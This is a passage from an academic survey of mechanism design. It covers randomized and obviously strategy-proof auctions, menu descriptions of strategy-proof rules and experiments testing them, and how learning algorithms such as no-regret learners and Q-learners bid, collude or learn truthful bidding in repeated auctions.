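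### What a random sample recovers

Ron's bound arises because the first bidder speaks when the mechanism has no information about the others. Ron and Schoepflin (2025), in *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, get round this by choosing some bidders at random to report their values without being able to win anything. These bidders' reports determine a price for each item, and the remaining bidders buy what they want at those prices.

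Suppose the values are additive, a fair coin decides whether each bidder joins the sample, and the price of each item is the highest value that sampled bidders report for it. With probability one quarter, the bidder who values an item most is outside the sample and the runner-up is in it. Then only the bidder who values the item most is willing to buy it at the posted price. On average, the auction therefore achieves at least a quarter of the highest possible total value, however many bidders and items there are.

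| Bidders' values | Best ratio without randomness | Ratio achieved with randomness | No random OSP mechanism beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | min{m, n} | 4 | 8/7 |
| Each bidder wants one item | min{m, n} | 2.72 | 8/7 |
| Identical items, and each bidder privately needs a certain number | min{m, n} | 400 | 1.2 |

A ratio of 8/7 means 87.5% of the best total, so some loss is unavoidable even with randomness. The true limits are still unknown, and the gap in the last row is very large. But a fixed ratio of 4 is far better than one that grows with the size of the auction.

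Ron and Schoepflin point out that bidders do not have to think about probabilities, because the draw comes first and every mechanism it might select is OSP. They accept that participants may find it hard to verify the draw. The sampled bidders' incentives are also weak. Honesty is obviously dominant for them only because nothing they say affects what they get, so they have no reason to think carefully about their values, and a seller would have to persuade them to turn up.

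### When a confusing mechanism serves the designer better

All these comparisons assume that the designer wants everyone to have an obviously dominant strategy. Jiangtao Li and Dworczak (2024) question that assumption in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?* They assume only that participants avoid obviously dominated strategies, meaning those that some other strategy obviously beats. An OSP mechanism is simple in the sense that it leaves each participant one reasonable strategy. Any other mechanism is complex, and the designer cannot predict how people will play it. She may still prefer a complex mechanism if she would be satisfied with the outcome however they play.

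Their main example is a platform that earns a fee when two traders, Ann and Bob, trade one share. Either trader can be the buyer or the seller. With the original amounts multiplied by three, Ann values the share at $0 or $2 and Bob values it at $1 or $3. Four times out of five, both have their lower value or both have their higher one. The buyer pays the platform a $1 fee on top of the price.

In the best OSP mechanism, the platform asks Ann whether she will sell at $0. If she refuses, it asks Bob whether he will sell at $1. If he refuses too, they do not trade. Both traders have obviously dominant strategies, but they fail to trade when both have their higher value, which happens 40% of the time. The platform earns $0.60 on average.

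Now the platform adds one more step. If Bob refuses his offer, it asks Ann whether she will sell at $2. This confuses her if she values the share at $0. She can sell at once for $0, or she can refuse in the hope of selling for $2 later. But if she refuses and Bob then accepts his offer, she has to pay $2 for a share that is worthless to her. Whichever she chooses, she and Bob trade, so the platform always earns $1. Li and Dworczak say that a complex mechanism strongly dominates the best simple one if, as here, the designer does better whatever confused participants do.

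The extra profit depends on letting Ann take a gamble that can leave her worse off than not taking part. Li and Dworczak show that if the platform must ensure that no reasonable strategy can leave her worse off in this way, no complex mechanism strongly dominates the simple one in this example.

Confusion can also help a benevolent designer. Suppose two people choose between options a, b and c, and the designer cares about whichever of them ends up less satisfied, and most of all about avoiding very bad outcomes. The best OSP mechanism makes one person a dictator. The designer could instead let the first person either pick a or b outright, or let the second person decide between a and c. The first person is confused only if she ranks c first, b second and a last. She can then take b, or let the second person decide and risk getting a in the hope of c. Either choice gives the designer a better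 result on average than dictatorship, because the second person has some influence.

More generally, suppose a mechanism would be simple if one type, like the person with the order c, b, a, did not exist. The designer may be able to give that type an obviously dominant strategy too, without changing the outcome for any of the others. Li and Dworczak prove that if this is ever impossible, there is some goal for which a complex mechanism strongly dominates the best simple one. They prove only that such a goal exists, and it may be an odd one. But they also show that with a fixed goal, a designer can gain by ignoring the types that keep a mechanism from being simple, if those types are rare enough.

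They also give a condition under which no complex mechanism strongly dominates the best simple one. Normally a designer has to make sure that no type gains by imitating any other. Consider an easier problem in which she only has to make sure that each type doesn't gain by imitating one particular other type, where the links between types form a tree that leads to a single type. The condition holds if this easier problem gives her no better result than the best simple mechanism. Selling one item for maximum revenue meets the condition under standard assumptions about how values are distributed, because the seller mainly has to stop bidders from imitating someone with a slightly lower value.

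A seller who runs a clock auction might still want a weaker kind of improvement, in which she never does worse and sometimes does better. Suppose she lets bidders jump ahead of the clock, and a bidder who values the item at $10 jumps from $3 to $8. This is a mistake, since the other bidders might have quit at $4. But it is not obviously dominated, because the jump might win the item at a gain of $2, while staying in until the clock reaches $10 might gain the bidder nothing. The seller earns the same as before if nobody jumps, and more on average if somebody does.

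Li and Dworczak take this logic to an extreme with a bet on a coin that almost always lands tails. The participant wins a huge sum on heads and loses the same sum on tails. Refusing the bet does not obviously beat accepting it, so the theory allows her to accept, and the seller's possible profit has no limit. They concede that few people would take the bet, which also shows how weak the theory's assumptions about people's good sense are. Better protection for participants helps here too. If a seller faces a single buyer and every reasonable strategy must leave the buyer no worse off than staying away, then a posted price is almost always safe from even this weaker kind of improvement, meaning that any complex alternative that sometimes earns the seller more will sometimes earn her less.

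## Explaining the rules instead of changing them

Deferred acceptance rarely has an OSP form, and neither median voting nor top trading cycles among three or more owners has one. Even where an OSP form exists, it may be too slow to use. An advertising exchange may have only milliseconds to run an auction, and a school district would have to halt the match each time it waited for one family to answer. In these cases, a designer can keep the sealed form and explain it better. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, look for ways to describe a rule to one participant at a time so that she can see why honesty is safe.

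### The menu

Hold everyone else's reports fixed. A participant's menu is the set of outcomes, with prices if any, that she could get by varying her own report. If f(t, r) is what she gets when she reports t and the others report r, her menu is

M(r) = { f(t, r) : t is any report she could make }.

The menu depends on r but not on her own report. Hammond proved in 1979 that a rule is strategy-proof exactly when every participant who reports honestly gets her favourite outcome from her menu, or one of her favourites if several tie. The menu contains only the outcomes that her possible reports would get her. If the rule is strategy-proof, none of these is better for her than the one she gets by being honest. Conversely, if honesty always gets her the best outcome on the menu, a lie can't get her anything better, because it can only get her an outcome from the same menu.

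A menu description therefore has two steps. The first works out her menu from the others' reports alone, and the second uses her own report to pick her favourite outcome from it. The proof that honesty is best takes one sentence: her report cannot change the menu, and an honest report gets her the best outcome on it.

Suppose three rivals in a second-price auction bid $7, $5 and $2. The fourth bidder's menu is then to win the item for $7 or to get nothing and pay nothing. If she values the item at $10, she prefers to win, and any bid above $7, whether $10 or $11, gets her the item for $7. If the highest rival bid is instead $12, her menu is to win for $12 or to get nothing and pay nothing. She prefers the second option, which is what her honest bid of $10 gets her.

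A second-price auction is usually described by saying that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the menu version, a bidder reads that her "price to win" is the highest bid anyone else makes, and that she buys at this price if her own bid is higher. She still does not know the price when she bids, so the auction is not OSP. But the same argument works at every price, so she does not have to compare bids range by range.

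Every strategy-proof rule has a menu description, but it may be clumsy. For deferred acceptance, an official could build a student's menu by rerunning the whole procedure once for each school, with only that school on her list, and adding the school to the menu if she gets in. Gonczarowski and colleagues suspect that real applicants would find this confusing or implausible, so they look for menu descriptions about as simple as the usual descriptions of the rules.

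The description of serial dictatorship needs no rewriting, since a participant's menu is whatever the people ahead of her have left. For top trading cycles, only the order of the steps has to change. The order in which cycles clear does not affect the result, so the official can first clear every cycle that forms without Ana, and the houses that remain are her menu. If Ben and Cleo want each other's houses, they swap, and Ana's menu is just her own house. If Ben wants Cleo's house and Cleo wants Ana's, no cycle forms without Ana, and all three houses are on her menu because whichever one she points to completes a cycle.

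### A menu for deferred acceptance

Gonczarowski and colleagues' main discovery is a short menu description of student-proposing deferred acceptance. From one student's point of view, it works as follows.

1. Leave her out, and run deferred acceptance among everyone else with the schools making the offers.
2. She "earns admission" at every school that ranks her above the student it ends up with, or that has a place left over.
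3. She gets the school she ranked highest among those where she has earned admission.

The three one-place schools whose priorities rule out an OSP version rank the students as follows: X ranks Ana, Ben, Cleo; Y ranks Ben, Cleo, Ana; and Z ranks Cleo, Ana, Ben. In the first case, Ben lists Z, X, Y and Cleo lists Y, Z, X. With Ana left out, X and Y both make Ben an offer and he keeps X, while Cleo accepts Z. Y then offers Cleo its place, and she gives up Z for it. Z offers Ben its place, and he gives up X. X then offers Cleo its place, but she turns it down, so X stays empty. The table shows this result and a second case, in which Ben and Cleo both list X, Z, Y.

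| The others' lists | X ends up with | Y ends up with | Z ends up with | Ana's menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben: Z, X, Y. Cleo: Y, Z, X | Nobody | Cleo | Ben | X and Z |
| Both: X, Z, Y | Ben | Nobody | Cleo | X and Y |

If Ana's true order is Y, X, Z, she gets X in the first case and Y in the second by submitting it honestly. Her honest list fails the obviousness test because of these two cases, since she might get X by being honest and could get Y by lying. The menus show that she still has no reason to lie, because Y is missing from the first menu due to what Ben and Cleo submitted, and Ana can't add it by changing her own list.

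The proof explains why the menu can be worked out with schools making the offers, even though students make the proposals in the actual rule. If a school is on Ana's menu, she would get it by listing it alone, since otherwise a student who wanted only that school would gain by lying. The same students find places in every stable matching, by a known theorem, so with that list she would also get the school if the schools made the offers. This requires the school to make her an offer. Each school works down its priority order, so it reaches her exactly when it would otherwise end up with someone it ranks below her, or with nobody.

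### Showing the incentive or showing the outcome

A student who reads this description can see why she should be honest, but not why two students never end up with the same place. Each student's menu comes from a separate imaginary run, and the other students' places in that run may differ from the ones they really get. The usual description makes it clear that no school admits more students than it has room for, but the proof that honesty is best is long and technical.

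A small change to the menu description can make it promise the same place to two students. Suppose students instead of schools made the proposals in the first step. There are two schools with one place each. P ranks Cleo, Ana, Ben, and Q ranks Ben, Ana, Cleo. Ana and Ben prefer P, and Cleo prefers Q. Without Ana, Ben would get P and Cleo would get Q. Both schools rank Ana above the student they hold, so she would be promised P. Without Cleo, P would hold Ana, whom it ranks below Cleo, and Q would hold Ben, whom it ranks above Cleo. So Cleo would be promised P as well. Honesty would still be best for everyone, but P could not keep both promises with only one place.

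Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that no small adjustment to the usual description of deferred acceptance makes both the incentive and the full outcome visible. The usual procedure goes down students' lists from the top and keeps a running record of who holds which place, which takes about 1,000 entries for 1,000 students and 1,000 schools. A description that goes through the lists the same way, but also works out one student's menu before completing the matching, needs a record that grows with the square of the number of students, which is nearly as much as storing everyone's full list. Other kinds of description can use less memory, but the ones they found are complicated algorithms that few applicants could follow.

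They argue that applicants mainly need to know what to report, and that officials can deal with whether the assignments are compatible with one another. This seems right for a family filling in its list, but such an explanation is less helpful to a family that wants to know afterwards why a neighbour's child got a place and theirs did not.

### Do better descriptions change behaviour?

In February 2022, Gonczarowski and colleagues tested menu descriptions on 200 American adults, using two simple rules. Under the first, the median of three votes, each a number from 1 to 5, won. Half the subjects read that the computer would sort the votes and elect the middle one. The other half read that the winner would be the number closest to their own vote among the other two votes and the numbers between them. If the other two votes are 2 and 4, for example, someone who votes 5 gets 4. The computer chose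 the other two votes at random, and nobody received advice on how to vote.

Over ten rounds, subjects voted for their best number 70% of the time with the usual description and 80% with the menu description. The share who did so in every round doubled, from 26% to 52%. This is a large effect for a few lines of text, and it matters more because no OSP version of median voting is available. The effect may be slightly inflated, because 11 people dropped out while reading the menu instructions, compared with 5 for the usual ones, and those who stayed may have been more capable or more patient.

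The menu description did not help with the second rule, a five-bidder second-price auction. Subjects bid within ten cents of their value 37% of the time with the usual description and 34% with the menu version. On the comprehension questions, 18 subjects who had read the menu version thought a winner would pay her own bid, compared with 8 who had read the usual one. Gonczarowski and colleagues had hoped the menu would remove this misunderstanding. They suspect that the two descriptions were too similar, since one mostly reverses the order of the other's sentences.

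Understanding and behaviour went together in the vote, but only with the menu description.

| Description of the vote | All comprehension answers right first time | Honest votes in this group | Honest votes among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 88 of 100 | 70% | 67% |
| Menu | 68 of 100 | 87% | 65% |

One reading is that understanding the menu also means understanding why to vote honestly, while finding the middle of three votes teaches nothing about incentives. But the menu questions were harder, so the 68 people who got them all right were a more select group than the 88 who did so with the usual description. Only 12 people made mistakes with the usual description, too few for a reliable comparison.

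In *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, Katuščák and Kittsteiner (2025) tested top trading cycles with a short summary and a description close to the clumsy version that reruns the procedure for every option. Their description also increased honest reporting, and the increase was larger among subjects who were better with numbers.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) then ran a laboratory experiment on deferred acceptance. They compared the usual description with the full menu description and with two shorter texts about incentives alone. One stated that a participant gets her highest-ranked option from a set her own list cannot affect, without explaining where the set comes from. The other resembled a textbook definition of strategy-proofness. A fifth, benchmark treatment gave no such information. The researchers measured separately whether participants could work out the procedure's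 results and whether they understood that reporting their true preferences was best.

Many participants learned to calculate the results of deferred acceptance with the help of an interactive display, but this did not mean they understood its incentives. The full menu description was harder to follow than the usual one, and participants understood the incentives about equally well after reading either. They understood them much better after reading the short menu text, which also worked better than the textbook definition. The idea of the menu seems to help, while the details of how schools fill it seem to make the incentives harder to understand. Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest that a real clearinghouse could publish the full menu description with the short version as a summary.

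Behaviour changed much less than understanding, and the average effects on honest play were small. However, participants whose understanding of the incentives exceeded a certain threshold played honestly at very high rates. This could mean that partial understanding is not enough and that too few people crossed the threshold to raise the average much. It could also mean that careful people score well on tests and play well whatever they read.

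These results weaken the hope that strategy-proof rules protect unsophisticated participants. In the vote and in top trading cycles, quick readers and numerate people gained the most. The menu description of the vote did little or no harm to those who struggled with it, but a description that mainly helps capable readers can still widen the gap between them and everyone else.

### Believing a description

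In theory, menu descriptions and obvious strategy-proofness are closely related. If an official collected everyone else's lists, showed Ana her menu and let her choose, her honest choice would be obviously dominant. It would even be strongly obviously dominant, because she would have no later moves to plan. But only one person can choose last, and a single description can work as a menu description for everyone only if the rule has an OSP form, as serial dictatorship does.

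A designer who describes the rule to one person at a time can explain rules that she could not run as OSP mechanisms. For example, no OSP auction can always give a painting and a vase to the people who value them most, even if each bidder values the pair at the sum of her values for the two items. But a menu description of this rule is easy to write. The price of each item is the highest rival bid for it, and the bidder gets every item for which her bid is above that price.

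A new description is also easy to adopt, because it leaves the incentives unchanged. Zhang compares presentations that draw attention to neighbouring strategies, such as the clock that replays sealed bids, to a hint on a hard mathematics problem whose short solution a student may not find alone. The same approach extends to software. Zhu and colleagues gave language models texts about the safety of honest play, and *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that enough feedback from the designer can make strategy-proof mechanisms robust to learning algorithms.

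Designers can give participants advice without explaining the rules. Hermstrüwer (2019), in *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, gave laboratory subjects information about the procedure, the best way to apply, or both. Under deferred acceptance, subjects reported more honestly when they were told the best strategy, whether or not the procedure was also explained. Under the Boston rule, where the best strategy is more complicated, the information did not change how often subjects used that strategy.

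Advice works only if people believe it and know what it means. In one video, the American medical match mentioned that research on its algorithm had led to a Nobel Prize, then told applicants to rank jobs in their true order of preference. Li recounts that Google also cited "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory" when it made a false claim about its advertising auction. An ordinary participant could not have told from the two announcements which to believe. Advice not to "strategise" can also sound like a moral command. Gonczarowski and colleagues mention a parent who complained to a school district, "you call this strategizing as if strategizing is a dirty word".

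A menu description lets a participant follow the argument for honesty herself, but she still has to believe that the description is true, and in particular that her report does not affect her menu. A seller who invents a bid just below hers is using her report to set her menu.

In a clock auction, by contrast, a bidder can check each choice without knowing how the seller sets the price. Gonczarowski and colleagues accept that their description of deferred acceptance does not reduce the trust applicants must place in a clearinghouse. The description may even require more trust, because an applicant cannot easily see how everyone's separate menus could combine into a workable assignment.

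## Learning algorithms as participants

Advertisers typically leave their bidding to software. In the usual arrangement, described by Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, an advertiser enters a few figures on a website, such as what a click is worth, and a program then bids in a long series of auctions. The program learns by trying various bids, tracking what they earn, and choosing the more profitable ones more often. It does not read the rules, so a better description of the auction makes no difference to it. An obviously strategy-proof design can help it only by changing the payoffs it observes.

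Suppose such a program bids in second-price auctions for items worth $10 each. If the highest rival bid is $4, then bids of $9, $10 and $11 all earn $6. If the highest rival bid is $15, all three earn nothing. Bids of $9 and $10 give different results only when the highest rival bid falls between them, and the same is true of $10 and $11. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, this happens for each pair in one round out of 20, and the honest bid of $10 earns an average of 2.5 cents more per round than either of the others. The program's payoff varies by several dollars between rounds because its rivals' bids vary. If it sees only what its own bid earned, it has to try each bid about 130,000 times before the difference is twice the typical random error in its estimate.

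The task is much easier if the program is told the highest rival bid after each round, because it can then work out what each of the three bids would have earned. A bid of $11 never earns more than a bid of $10, and after about 20 rounds, on average, the program encounters a round in which the $11 bid would have earned less.

A program that learns only from its own payoffs has to compare different bids from different rounds, in which its rivals may also have bid differently. Its problem is therefore much like that of Li's agent, who cannot compare two bids while holding the rivals' bids fixed.

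### Strategies that overwhelm others

Computer scientists studied this problem years before Li's paper. In *Learning and Implementation on the Internet*, Friedman and Shenker (1998) considered programs that share resources over a network. These programs know very little about each other or about how their payoffs arise, and some adjust much faster than others. They argued that the usual predictions of game theory do not apply in this setting, not even the prediction that players will avoid dominated strategies.

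They based a different prediction on a stronger relation between strategies. Strategy s overwhelms strategy s′ if

lowest payoff from s > highest payoff from s′,

where each side covers everything the other players might do. A game is O-solvable if repeatedly deleting overwhelmed strategies leaves each player with only one. Greenwald, in a doctoral thesis from 1999, illustrates the difference between overwhelming and dominating with two small games.

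| Player's move | Game 1, others play left | Game 1, others play right | Game 2, others play left | Game 2, others play right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Bottom | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Top dominates bottom in both games, but overwhelms it only in Game 1. In Game 2, a learner might happen to play top when the others play right and bottom when they play left. It would then get 2 from top and 3 from bottom, and conclude that bottom is better. This can't happen in Game 1, because every payoff from top is higher than every payoff from bottom. The learner can therefore compare the two actions correctly without knowing what the others did, or even that there are others.

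Friedman and Shenker studied what they call reasonable learners, which quickly find the best action in a stable environment and keep adapting if it changes. They proved that these learners end up playing only strategies that survive the repeated deletion of overwhelmed strategies, even if their speeds differ greatly.

A strategy that is merely dominant has no such guarantee. In *Learning in Network Contexts*, Greenwald, Friedman and Shenker study programs that do not know their own payoff functions and observe only the results of their play. Greenwald's thesis reports such simulations with six learning algorithms in the following game.

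| Row player's move | Column player plays left | Column player plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Row gets 1, column gets 2 | Row gets 3, column gets 0 |
| Bottom | Row gets 0, column gets 0 | Row gets 2, column gets 1 |

Top is dominant for the row player, and left is the column player's best reply to it. When both players updated at the same speed, all six algorithms settled on top and left. When the row player updated much more slowly, they settled on bottom and right. For the no-regret algorithms, the outcome changed when the row player was between 10 and 100 times slower, and for the others when it was between 100 and 1,000 times slower.

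A slow row player keeps playing each action long enough for the column player to adapt. The column player learns to play left against top, which then earns the row player about 1, and right against bottom, which then earns about 2. Since the row player does better with bottom, it would be odd to call that choice a mistake. Dominance compares actions while holding the other player's behavior fixed, but here the other player has time to react.

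Obvious dominance and overwhelming both compare one strategy's worst case with another's best case, but Li points out that neither the second-price auction nor the clock auction is O-solvable. Overwhelming compares whole strategies, chosen before the game starts. In a clock auction, a bidder who plans to quit at $6 might win the item for almost nothing, while one who plans to quit at $10 might win nothing. Obvious dominance excludes that win because it compares the two plans only once the clock has reached $6. Even then, staying may earn no more than quitting, and overwhelming does not allow ties.

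### When second-price bidders learn to be honest

Most research on learning in auctions concerns no-regret learners. Over T rounds, a no-regret learner satisfies

(total payoff of the best single bid in hindsight − total payoff earned) / T → 0

as T grows. One standard example is the multiplicative-weights algorithm. It keeps a weight for every possible bid and chooses bids with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that is larger the more that bid would have earned. This version therefore needs to know what every bid would have earned, and not just the one it made.

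Multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate belongs to a broad class called mean-based algorithms. If one bid would have earned more than γt less in total than another over t rounds, a mean-based algorithm plays the worse bid with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero over time.

In *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) proved that mean-based bidders learn to bid truthfully in second-price auctions. In their model, each bidder gets a new random value in every round. The bidders first go through a long exploration phase, bidding at random. After that, each bids its value with high probability in every round.

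The proof shows that honest bidding builds a lead and keeps it. During exploration, the top rival bid is random, so every dishonest bid sometimes loses money or misses a profit. Once the rivals have learned to be honest, their bids are still random because their values are. Feng and colleagues assume that the highest rival value has at least some minimum probability of falling on each point of the grid of possible bids, so no pair of bids remains tied forever. The hardest step of the proof covers the period in between, when everyone is still learning.

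Kolumbus and Nisan reached a different result by keeping the values fixed. With their figures multiplied by ten, one bidder values every item at $10 and the other at $5, and both use multiplicative weights. The higher-value bidder soon wins every time. It would pay $5 if both bid honestly, but in the simulations it paid about $2.70 on average.

Once the stronger bidder always bids above $5, the weaker one earns nothing from any bid between $0 and $5, so it has no reason to raise its bid to $5 and in the long run keeps using the whole range. The price of $2.70 is close to the $2.50 expected if the weaker bidder bid at random between $0 and $5. The stronger bidder has no reason to settle on $10, since every bid above $5 wins at the same price. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the stronger bidder's bids end up spread evenly between $5 and $10. Neither bidder has any regret in the technical sense,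 because no single bid would have earned it more.

Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, attribute the conflicting results to whether the ranking of the bidders changes over time. If values change from round to round, each bidder faces varying competition and sees rounds in which honest bidding would have done better. If values stay fixed, the weaker bidder stops seeing such rounds. Kolumbus and Nisan instead emphasise the exploration phase in Feng and colleagues' model. Exploration helps, but with fixed values, honest bidding's lead in cumulative payoff stops growing when exploration ends. The threshold γt can keep rising, so a mean-based algorithm may eventually be free to ignore that lead.

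Learning speed also matters when values are fixed. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that if the winner learns at least as fast as the runner-up, the runner-up keeps bidding below its value on average, however long the auctions continue. If the runner-up learns strictly faster, it learns to bid its value in second-price auctions. A slow winner keeps making some bids below $5 for longer, and a fast runner-up learns more from each one.

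| Source | Values | Exploration at the start | Runner-up's bids in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | New in each round | Yes | Honest with high probability |
| Kolumbus and Nisan | Fixed | No | Below its value on average |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Fixed | No | Honest only if it learns faster than the winner |

Aggarwal and colleagues think fixed values are realistic for online advertising, where several auctions may happen every second and an advertiser's values can stay the same for a day or a week. Kolumbus and Nisan expect sellers to lose less in real auctions than in their simulations, because real auctions have more bidders and the bidders' values vary, but they doubt that the loss is small. The low price also gives some advertisers a reason to misstate their values to their own software.

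In a first-price auction, where bidding one's true value is a poor strategy, the same algorithms come closer to what a seller would expect. In the simulations, the stronger bidder won and paid about the weaker one's value. The winner pays its own bid, so the stronger bidder lowers its bid until it is just above its rival's. The rival's bids near $5 then have a real chance of winning, so the rival keeps making them. Different bids earn different payoffs in this auction, whereas in the second-price auction most earn the same.

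### Breaking the ties with a lottery

Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the seller supply the missing variation with a randomised auction in which an honest bid is strictly better than any other. They show how to modify any strategy-proof auction to work this way while changing its results very little.

For example, a seller could run an ordinary second-price auction 99% of the time. In the other 1% of rounds, she could pick one of the two bidders at random, draw a price between $0 and $10, and sell to that bidder if its bid is at least that high. A bidder with a value of $5 who bids $4 misses a profitable purchase whenever she picks it and the price falls between $4 and $5. The bidder loses only $1 every 4,000 rounds on average, but the loss accumulates, and an advertising platform can run 4,000 auctions in about an hour.

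The lottery sometimes gives the item to the bidder who values it less, so the seller wants to use it as little as necessary. Aggarwal and colleagues measure how much revenue she loses compared with a second-price auction among honest bidders. Over T rounds, the loss grows roughly like T^(3/4) if she uses one auction throughout, and roughly like √T if she starts with a lottery that speeds up learning and then switches to an ordinary second-price auction. Ignoring constant factors, the losses over a million rounds are about 32,000 and 1,000 units, respectively. She has to fix the date of the switch in advance, or bidders could gain by influencing it.

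*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where bidders can pay each other. If the payments make one bid strictly dominant for a no-regret learner, the learner comes to use only that bid. A strict advantage helps a learner even when the strategy is not obviously dominant. Adding a lottery, however, probably makes the auction harder for a human bidder to understand.

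### How algorithms drift away from a dominant strategy

The bidders in these models at least know what every bid would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza study algorithms that often lack this information, such as Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each action is worth. After choosing action a and receiving payoff r, it changes only the estimate for a:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (r − old estimate).

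The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The full version of the formula also includes a term for future payoffs. The algorithm usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, but in a small share of rounds it explores by choosing at random.

Banchio and Mantegazza let two such algorithms play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player has $2 and can keep it or invest it in a common pool, which grows by a factor g and is then shared equally. With g = 1.8, the payoffs are as follows.

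| Player's move | Other player invests | Other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | $3.60 | $1.80 |
| Keep | $3.80 | $2.00 |

Keeping is the dominant strategy, but with g this high the algorithms invest most of the time. While both invest, each occasionally tries keeping, earns $3.80, and raises its estimate of what keeping is worth. Eventually one switches to keeping. The other then earns only $1.80 by investing and soon switches too. Now both earn $2, so their estimates for keeping fall quickly. They rarely invest during this phase, so their estimates for investing stay close to what they were when both invested. Both therefore return to investing, and the cycle repeats.

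Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Neither algorithm punishes the other, communicates or remembers earlier moves. Each compares what investing earned when both invested (roughly $3.60) with what keeping earned when both kept ($2). Li's agent could make the same comparison, since keeping might bring only $2 and investing might bring $3.60. If keeping overwhelmed investing, comparing payoffs from different rounds in this way could not make investing look better.

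More exploration breaks the cycle. In the simplified model where both algorithms start with the same estimates, they are certain to learn the dominant strategy only if they choose at random in at least a share

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

of all rounds. For g = 1.8, this is about two-thirds, while researchers usually set exploration at 10% or less. An algorithm that chose at random so often would learn the right strategy but frequently fail to use it.

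The same thing can happen in auctions. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers who could bid on three search keywords, each sold in a separate second-price auction with a minimum price of $1. The first keyword suited one advertiser, the second suited the other, and the third suited both equally. Advertisers always bid their true value for a click in the auctions they entered, so each advertiser's algorithm only had to decide which auctions to enter. The values were always at least $1, so entering all three was a dominant strategy.

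In more than half of 50 runs, the algorithms learned to enter all three auctions. In 18 runs, they split the market, with each advertiser avoiding the keyword that suited its rival. This raised their average payoffs from 0.3 to 0.6 per round at the seller's expense. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both players gain if both abandon their dominant strategies. Li's theorem about coalitions shows that this cannot happen in an OSP mechanism.

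Q-learners do better when only one item is for sale. Aggarwal and colleagues report that in experiments by Banchio and Skrzypacz and by Rawat, Q-learners learned to bid truthfully in second-price auctions but colluded in first-price auctions. With no-regret learners, however, the first-price auction was the one that gave the seller the expected price. A designer therefore needs to know what kind of learning algorithms will bid, and what they observe, before choosing an auction.

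### Feedback about the other possible reports

Banchio and Mantegazza trace the problem to estimates that change at different speeds. An algorithm often updates its estimate for its favourite action but rarely updates the rest, so its estimates are based on different periods. They prove that an algorithm that updates all its estimates at the same speed learns its dominant strategy, provided every combination of the other participants' actions keeps occurring at least occasionally. An algorithm can update this way if, after each round, it can work out what each of its other actions would have earned.

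Asker, Fershtman and Pakes simulated two firms setting prices, and their results support this explanation. The algorithms learned to charge high prices when they updated only their estimate of what the price they had charged would earn. They competed when they updated the estimates for all prices, using what each would have earned against the rival's actual price.

A mechanism designer can supply the missing information. Banchio and Mantegazza call a strategy-proof mechanism learning-robust if every participant that uses such an algorithm learns to report truthfully. They prove that suitable feedback after each round makes any strategy-proof mechanism learning-robust. The designer could reveal everyone's reports, but this might help participants collude. Showing each participant their own menu is the most private feedback that still lets them calculate what each of their other possible reports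 would have earned.

In a second-price auction, the menu depends only on the highest rival bid. Google already reports this number after its display advertising auctions as the "minimum bid to win". With two advertising slots, the menu depends on the two highest rival bids. Suppose the first slot brings 100 clicks and the second 80, the bids per click are $5, $4, $3 and $2, and each winner pays for the harm its presence does to the other bidders. The $2 bidder needs to learn the $5 and $4 bids, but not the $3 bid. It can then work out that a bid between $4 and $5 would have won the second slot for 80 × $4 = $320, and that a bid above $5 would have won the first for another 20 × $5, or $420 in total.

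In the auctions that Kolumbus and Nisan studied, the weaker bidder already knew what every bid would have earned. This feedback did not help it choose among bids up to its value, because all of them would have earned nothing. The theorem does not apply there because the stronger bidder had stopped making low bids. Learners therefore need feedback about the bids they did not make, and rivals' bids must vary enough for that feedback to distinguish between bids. The lottery is designed to provide this variation, and a Q-learner that explores also provides some incidentally.

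A bidder also has to trust the feedback. A seller who invents a rival bid can also report it as the minimum bid to win. The algorithm would then learn from false data, and its owner might never notice.

### Learners that avoid dominated actions

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, look for a property of the algorithms themselves that would prevent collusion. They start from a market where two firms repeatedly set prices. In earlier simulations by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learners in this market usually captured about 70% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make. Nisan and Zerah prove that no-regret learners can collude there too.

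Their condition concerns how often an action has done badly. An action a is δ-dominated by a′ up to time t if

(number of rounds so far in which a did at least as well as a′) ≤ δt.

For a small δ, this means that a has nearly always done worse. A learner is domination-avoiding if it almost never plays such actions in the long run. When all the players are domination-avoiding, they learn to avoid every action that is strictly worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. They then learn to avoid every action that becomes strictly worse once those are gone, and so on. In the pricing market, only prices close to the competitive price remain.

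Many algorithms qualify, including all mean-based ones and multiplicative weights with a learning rate that falls over time. Nisan and Zerah attribute the failure of Calvano's Q-learners to foresight: these algorithms can learn that a price cut today leads to a price war tomorrow, and so accept a lower payoff now for a higher one later. But foresight cannot fully explain the failure of Q-learners in general, because the algorithms studied by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes gave no weight to future payoffs and still charged high prices when they updated only their estimate for the price they had charged.

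The result does not guarantee honest bidding in a second-price auction, despite the paper's title. When two bids do equally well in a round, that round counts in favour of the worse bid. Suppose the honest bid is $10 and the top rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20. A bid of $11 then does at least as well as $10 in 95% of rounds, so it is far from δ-dominated for a small δ. The bidders that Kolumbus and Nisan studied also use a domination-avoiding algorithm, and the weaker bidder still bids below its value.

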